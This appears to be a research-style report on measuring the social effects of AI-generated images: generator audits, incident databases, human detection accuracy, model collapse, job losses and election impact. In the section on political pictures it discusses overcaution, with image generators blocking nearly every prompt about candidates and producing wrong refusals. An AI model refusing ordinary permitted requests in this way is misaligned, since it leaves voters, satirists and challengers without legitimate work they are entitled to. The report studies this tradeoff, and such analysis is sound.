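With 300 prompts, five runs, two modes and six tools, a round would produce up to 18,000 pictures, not counting reworded prompts. At an assumed five cents each, they would cost $900. Grading them would take one rater 100 hours at 20 seconds per picture. A university or a regulator could afford a monthly round, and a smaller weekly one around elections would catch sudden changes like Stability AI's.

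### Text that rejects a claim, pictures that illustrate it

The Brennan Center also tested six chatbots on text, posing as users who believed that voting machines were rigged or that noncitizens voted in large numbers. All six rejected every false claim, even under repeated questioning, but half of their responses contained an inaccurate detail or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly stated that ballots are counted only when party observers are present. In tests by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots also mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

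A user could therefore ask a chatbot whether election workers were stuffing drop boxes, get a firm denial, and then have it generate a fake photograph of a worker doing so. These responses are less contradictory than they sound, because a question about fraud has a true answer, while a request for a picture makes no claim and may come from a novelist or film-maker. The false claim often comes later, in a caption, when someone shares the picture outside the chat without the chatbot's denial.

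Providers could narrow the gap by having the chat model, which can already recognise the false claim, judge how a picture is likely to be used. Such a check may be why the slower ChatGPT handled the Homeland Security memo better in spring. It would also lead to more wrong refusals, as OpenAI found when it let GPT-4o's chat model decline image requests.

The chatbots did much worse when the researchers uploaded the fakes and asked whether they were real. Many accepted even their own pictures as real, and some made up an event that the picture supposedly showed or credited it to a photographer. Gemini improved in August once it started to read the data attached to the files, and its answers also became more open about what it couldn't determine. But in October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots still weren't looking for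 the labels that California requires.

### Should a generator refuse political pictures?

Ahmed wants companies to treat election content as a sensitive category and sometimes refuse requests outright. CCDH wants safeguards against any deceptive picture of a candidate or public figure. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, took the opposite view when the company loosened its rules, writing that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

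Politicians now use these tools for mockery and self-promotion. An advertisement from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos that portrayed JD Vance as oafish, a year after signing a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes cartoonish advertisements for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate as closer to memes than to deepfakes. A rule against all pictures of politicians would prohibit this material along with the fakes. Challengers and ordinary voters would lose the most because they can't hire an illustrator.

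American laws on election deepfakes vary by state. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), 29 states have such laws in effect, and courts have permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Maryland bans these deepfakes all year, while Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set period before an election. Many other states require a disclosure and are more lenient towards obvious satire.

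Broad blocking also restricts speech when people most want to discuss politics. In the weeks around the 2024 election, Stability AI blocked nearly every prompt about the presidential tickets, even though the prompts came from news headlines and included ordinary scenes such as a candidate campaigning. In the month before the vote, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two tickets, but that total does not show how many were jokes.

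ChatGPT's October behaviour is a better compromise for pictures of the voting process. A cartoon can make a point about election fraud, even a mistaken one, but nobody can pass it off as security camera footage. Film-makers and teachers lose some realism under this rule, but they can get it by other means. The same rule should apply to forged government memos and newspaper front pages, because a real institution's authority makes them more believable.

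Realistic pictures of candidates are harder to judge, since a joke may depend on the candidate looking real. A generator could allow clearly absurd pictures, such as Cuomo washing windows, and refuse ones that viewers might mistake for news photographs, such as Biden in a hospital bed. It would often get borderline cases wrong, and supporters of the two parties would disagree about which decisions were wrong. A provider that uses this rule should therefore publish its refusal rates for comparable requests about each party's candidates.

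## Incident databases and the slow effects on society

Sending prompts to an image generator shows what it will draw, but not what happens after someone shares the result. Two public databases collect news reports of what happens next. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor almost entirely with software, while the AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Both work best for harm that happens on a particular day. Measuring effects that build up over years, such as a loss of trust in photographs, requires other methods.

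### Software as the editor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents and hazards in the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into events, and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harmed people's health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disrupted critical infrastructure. It is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm.

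The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. In December 2025, for example, a fake photograph of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread after a small earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half, and 32 services were late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) lists eleven articles, five of them from Romanian news sites. The model labelled ten as describing an incident. It rejected the BBC's article because a chatbot had helped to analyse the picture, so it classed AI as part of the solution. The software would have dropped the event if that article had been the only one. The model accepted a Yahoo article with the same headline.

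The model can also overstate harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* classifies Reuters' tests of Grok as an incident in which people suffered harm, although the reporters had uploaded pictures of themselves and each other.

### Human editors

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The harm must also be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the system. Reports about the same event share one entry.

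The two databases define incidents differently. The human editors normally don't count a test failure with no consequences outside the test, so Reuters' tests would probably not qualify. But they do count near harm, such as when a bank employee stops a victim from paying a scammer. The OECD defines an incident as actual harm. Yet according to its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software classified a Taiwanese romance scam with AI-generated pictures as an incident even though bank staff and police stopped it before the 81-year-old target lost any money.

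### A wolf in Daejeon

On April 8, 2026, a wolf named Neukgu dug his way out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. An AI-generated picture of a wolf trotting through an intersection spread online, and the city government and major news outlets shared it, according to The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026). On April 23, six days after the wolf's recapture, police arrested a man in his 40s for spreading the picture.

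The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Wolf Photo Disrupts Emergency Response in Daejeon* (2026) dates the event to April 24, when the arrest became news. It classifies the event as an incident because the picture disrupted the emergency response.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484* dates the incident to April 8 and cites one BBC report. According to the entry, police allege that the man used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a street photograph and posted the result in a company group chat. The authorities then reportedly used the picture in alerts and briefings and redirected the search. Police traced him through security cameras and records of AI use. Daniel Atherton edited the entry, and software classified it as "False or misleading information". The entry lists Neukgu, the emergency services and the people of Daejeon among those allegedly harmed.

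A researcher counting incidents by date would therefore find the same picture listed under dates 16 days apart in the two databases. This hardly matters for a yearly total, but it could make a fake that spread just before an election seem to have appeared after the vote.

### What a rising count measures

The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1,618. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny of AI explains part of the rise.

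Editors' choices also affect the count. The database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, an increase of 36%. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports about Kosovo's election prompted a search through older local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without them, the increase would have been 22% at most. The previous batch also contained old cases from Atherton's searches of news from south-eastern Europe, so neither percentage measures how fast harm grew.

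The OECD's monitor held about 19,700 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD says incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events a day and 1% of them are incidents. If coverage doubles and the share falls to 0.8%, the number of incidents rises from 10 to 16 a day. The share can also fall without AI becoming safer, for example if the press publishes more articles about AI companies' stock prices. A useful rate would measure harmful events relative to use, for example per million generated images.

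Incidents can also differ greatly in size. The editors gave the wolf picture one entry and the surge of sexualised pictures on X, an estimated 3 million images, one main entry, Incident 1329. Atherton described the batch containing Incident 1329 in February 2026.

Many harms never become news. In Thorn's survey, one teenager in 17 had been the victim of a deepfake nude. If that rate held for the roughly 20 million Americans aged 13 to 17, more than a million of them would have been victims. Yet the database added only 12 entries about synthetic sexual images worldwide from May to July. Families and schools have good reasons to keep such cases private. When the press does report a case, it often cannot name the tool. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

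Other harms have no particular date or victim. Atherton and McGregor's rules exclude general trends and treat studies of patterns as "issues" unless they identify individual events. These rules keep the database orderly, but they also prevent it from measuring slow changes in society.

### Telling generated pictures from photographs

Tests show that people are poor at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. In *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to judge 128 faces each. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People in another group, who received training and feedback, were right 59% of the time.

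Roca and colleagues at Microsoft ran a much larger online quiz with many kinds of picture (*How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?*, 2025). More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and got 62% right. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The higher score does not show that people had improved since 2022, because the pictures and generators were different.

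Participants in both studies were told that some pictures were fake, a warning people rarely get before looking at a news feed. Repeated tests should report accuracy on real and fake pictures separately, because the overall score can stay the same while people become more suspicious of real photographs. Suppose people correctly accept 70% of real photographs and spot 54% of fakes, for an overall score of 62%. If a few years later they accept 54% and spot 70%, the score is unchanged, but they now reject nearly half of the real photographs.

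### Doubt about genuine pictures

A politician caught in a scandal can claim that the evidence is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether this works in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then saw either a claim that the story was misinformation or another response, such as an apology. The false claim won back some support when participants read about the scandal, but not when they saw a video of it. The experiments did not test still photographs, and people may trust video less now.

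Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of individual cases. The AI Incident Database's additions for May to July 2026 include reports that Gemini and Grok wrongly said a real photograph of graves after a strike on an Iranian school showed an unrelated disaster. In another case, Grok reportedly called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. These errors matter because people use chatbots to check pictures during a war, but they do not show how often the public rejects genuine evidence. Researchers could measure that by selecting a fixed number of verified news photographs each month and counting how many draw prominent claims that they are fake.

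### The share of misinformation that uses generated pictures

The best measurement comes from fact-checkers' archives. For *AMMeBa* (2024), Dufour and colleagues at Google and other organisations used trained raters to label media from about 136,000 fact-checks. AI-generated images were a tiny share of manipulated images until early 2023 and then rose quickly, but the most common trick was to put a false caption on a real picture, which takes no software. Meta reported that during the main elections of 2024, AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated.

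Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important and can be checked, so their archives are not a random sample of what people see. The labelled data also ends in late 2023, before the generators people use now were released.

Running a detector over a random sample would avoid the fact-checkers' selection, but the detector's mistakes would then dominate the result. If $q$ is the share it flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the true share is

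$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose that 2% of pictures are generated and that the detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 6.8% of the pictures, and the formula recovers the true 2%. If the detector's makers then reduce the false positive rate to 4% and the researchers keep using the old figure, their estimate will fall to about 1%, even though the true share is still 2%. Researchers therefore need to recheck the detector in each round, using pictures whose origin is known.

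### Sameness

In *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs* (2025), Hintze and colleagues had one AI model generate a picture, another describe it and the first generate a new picture from the description, over and over. They ran 700 of these chains, and the pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock scenes, such as lighthouses and grand interiors, whatever the starting prompt. People seldom use generators this way, because they change the prompt when they dislike a dull picture.

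Zhou and Lee's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024) analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site and compared artists who took up AI with those who did not. The adopters published 25% more, and viewers became 50% more likely to mark one of their works as a favourite. Their subjects became less novel on average, although the most novel became more so. Visual novelty fell both on average and among the most novel works. This is good evidence of sameness on one site, but artists chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may have been changing their style anyway. Sameness in how generators depict people is easier to test because the tester controls the prompts, as in the audits of gender and race.

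### Models trained on their own output

Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated the result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023) by training image generators on pictures from earlier generators, round after round. Without enough new real photographs in each round, the pictures became worse or less varied.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objected that such experiments often throw away the old data, whereas the web keeps it. They compared the two cases mathematically for a simple model that fits a line to noisy data. If $E$ is the first model's error, then after $n$ rounds

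$$E_{\text{replace}}=nE,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}\le E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<1.65\,E$$

When each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, it makes up $1/i$ of the total in round $i$. It therefore shifts the model $1/i$ as much as it would if it replaced them, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times the original if each batch replaces the last, and at most 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. Experiments with text, molecules and images showed the same pattern.

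Model collapse has so far been seen only in laboratory experiments. In practice, developers keep adding to their data and filter it, and newer generators follow prompts better than older ones. A slow loss of rare subjects would be harder to notice than a general decline, but developers could check for it by giving each new model the same few hundred prompts for uncommon things, such as regional costumes.

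### Work for illustrators

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined about 1.4 million job posts from a large freelancing website. It compared posts for work that AI could do with posts for work that it could not easily replace, before and after the new tools appeared. Within a year of the release of popular image generators, posts for image creation had fallen by 17% relative to the comparison group. This comparison makes the study convincing, since a general slump in freelancing would have affected both kinds of work. But the data ends in July 2023 and covers one website, where many jobs are small.

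In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, which would make this figure too high. The survey does not show how many illustrators have left the profession.

The incident databases capture almost none of this loss, because an illustrator whose regular client stops calling has no event to report. Only 5 of the 148 entries that Atherton grouped by theme concern economic and employment harm. An earlier batch includes two books that reportedly lost their place in a New Zealand award because of AI-generated covers, but that case made news because a prize was at stake and a rule applied.

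### Did generated images change elections?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not happen. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of changing votes by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero in American general elections. Another experiment removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars achieve so little, a fake photograph from a stranger is unlikely to achieve more. Voters also interpret what they see through long-standing loyalties, and a false picture mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

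This is persuasive about vote totals in national elections. It is weaker for a close local race, or for a fake that appears the day before the vote and tells people that their polling station has closed. Small effects are also very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a shift of half a percentage point in an evenly divided vote, an experiment needs about

$$\frac{2\times 0.25\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.005^2}\approx 157{,}000$$

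people in each of two groups. No study of generated images in 2024 came close to that, so the evidence rules out a large effect but not one that could decide a very close contest.

Evidence from later elections mostly concerns how much AI-generated material circulated. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 27 viral AI-generated items across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* summarises a study that found at least 40 in Brazil between February and June 2026, before the official campaign began. Detection tools often failed to identify them. The two counts used different methods, so they do not measure growth, and neither shows that a picture changed anyone's vote.

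The Brennan Center's tests are better evidence that convincing fakes were easy to make in 2026. They don't refute Simon and Altay's argument, which is that the main obstacle is persuading voters, not making good fakes. But a fake can do harm without changing an election's result. A false picture of an election worker stuffing a ballot box may lead to threats against her even if it changes no votes, and a study of vote shares would not detect that harm.

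### What a monitoring programme would need

To track these effects, researchers need access to data, the same measurement from before and after a change, and a comparison group that the change did not affect.

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fact-checks and artworks from before generators spread | An early measure of how often people rejected genuine photographs |
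| Repeated sample | Daily news collection by the OECD | A random sample of pictures that people actually see |
| Platform data | A right of access for approved researchers in the EU | A similar right in most other countries |
| Provider data | Reports to authorities of the most serious incidents in the EU and California | Regular totals of requests, blocks and complaints |
| Comparison group | Occupations that AI affects less, and places with different laws | Experiments by platforms that outsiders can check |

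Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study serious risks. This access is more useful than the platforms' risk reports, since X left Grok out of three of its own. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 does not cover an image generator that works outside such a platform.

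Reporting duties for AI developers cannot replace monitoring of slow effects. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. A gradual rise in fake landlord photographs or a fall in commissions would never qualify.

If about 2% of public images on a large platform were AI-generated, a quarterly random sample of 3,000 would measure that share to within half a percentage point. Three raters who each spent two minutes on every image would need 300 hours per platform for each sample. They would also record whether the image misled viewers and whether the platform labelled it, because some generated images, such as a picture of a cake, do no harm.

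The monitoring method has to stay the same for years, or researchers must measure the effect of changing it. The OECD switched from older software to language models in November 2024 and is reclassifying earlier events so that the two periods are comparable. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* likewise suggests using language models to apply new categories to old records. A monitoring programme should therefore store the original pictures and articles as well as the labels.

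Finding a comparison group is the hardest part of studying these slow effects, since generators reached most countries at about the same time. Platforms could create one by withholding new provenance labels from a random 5% of users for the first three months. Researchers would then compare how often each group shared fakes and how often it rejected genuine photographs. Platforms routinely run such tests on advertisements and page layouts. California's labelling duties will make the test harder to run there from January 2027, but platforms could still run it in places without such a law.
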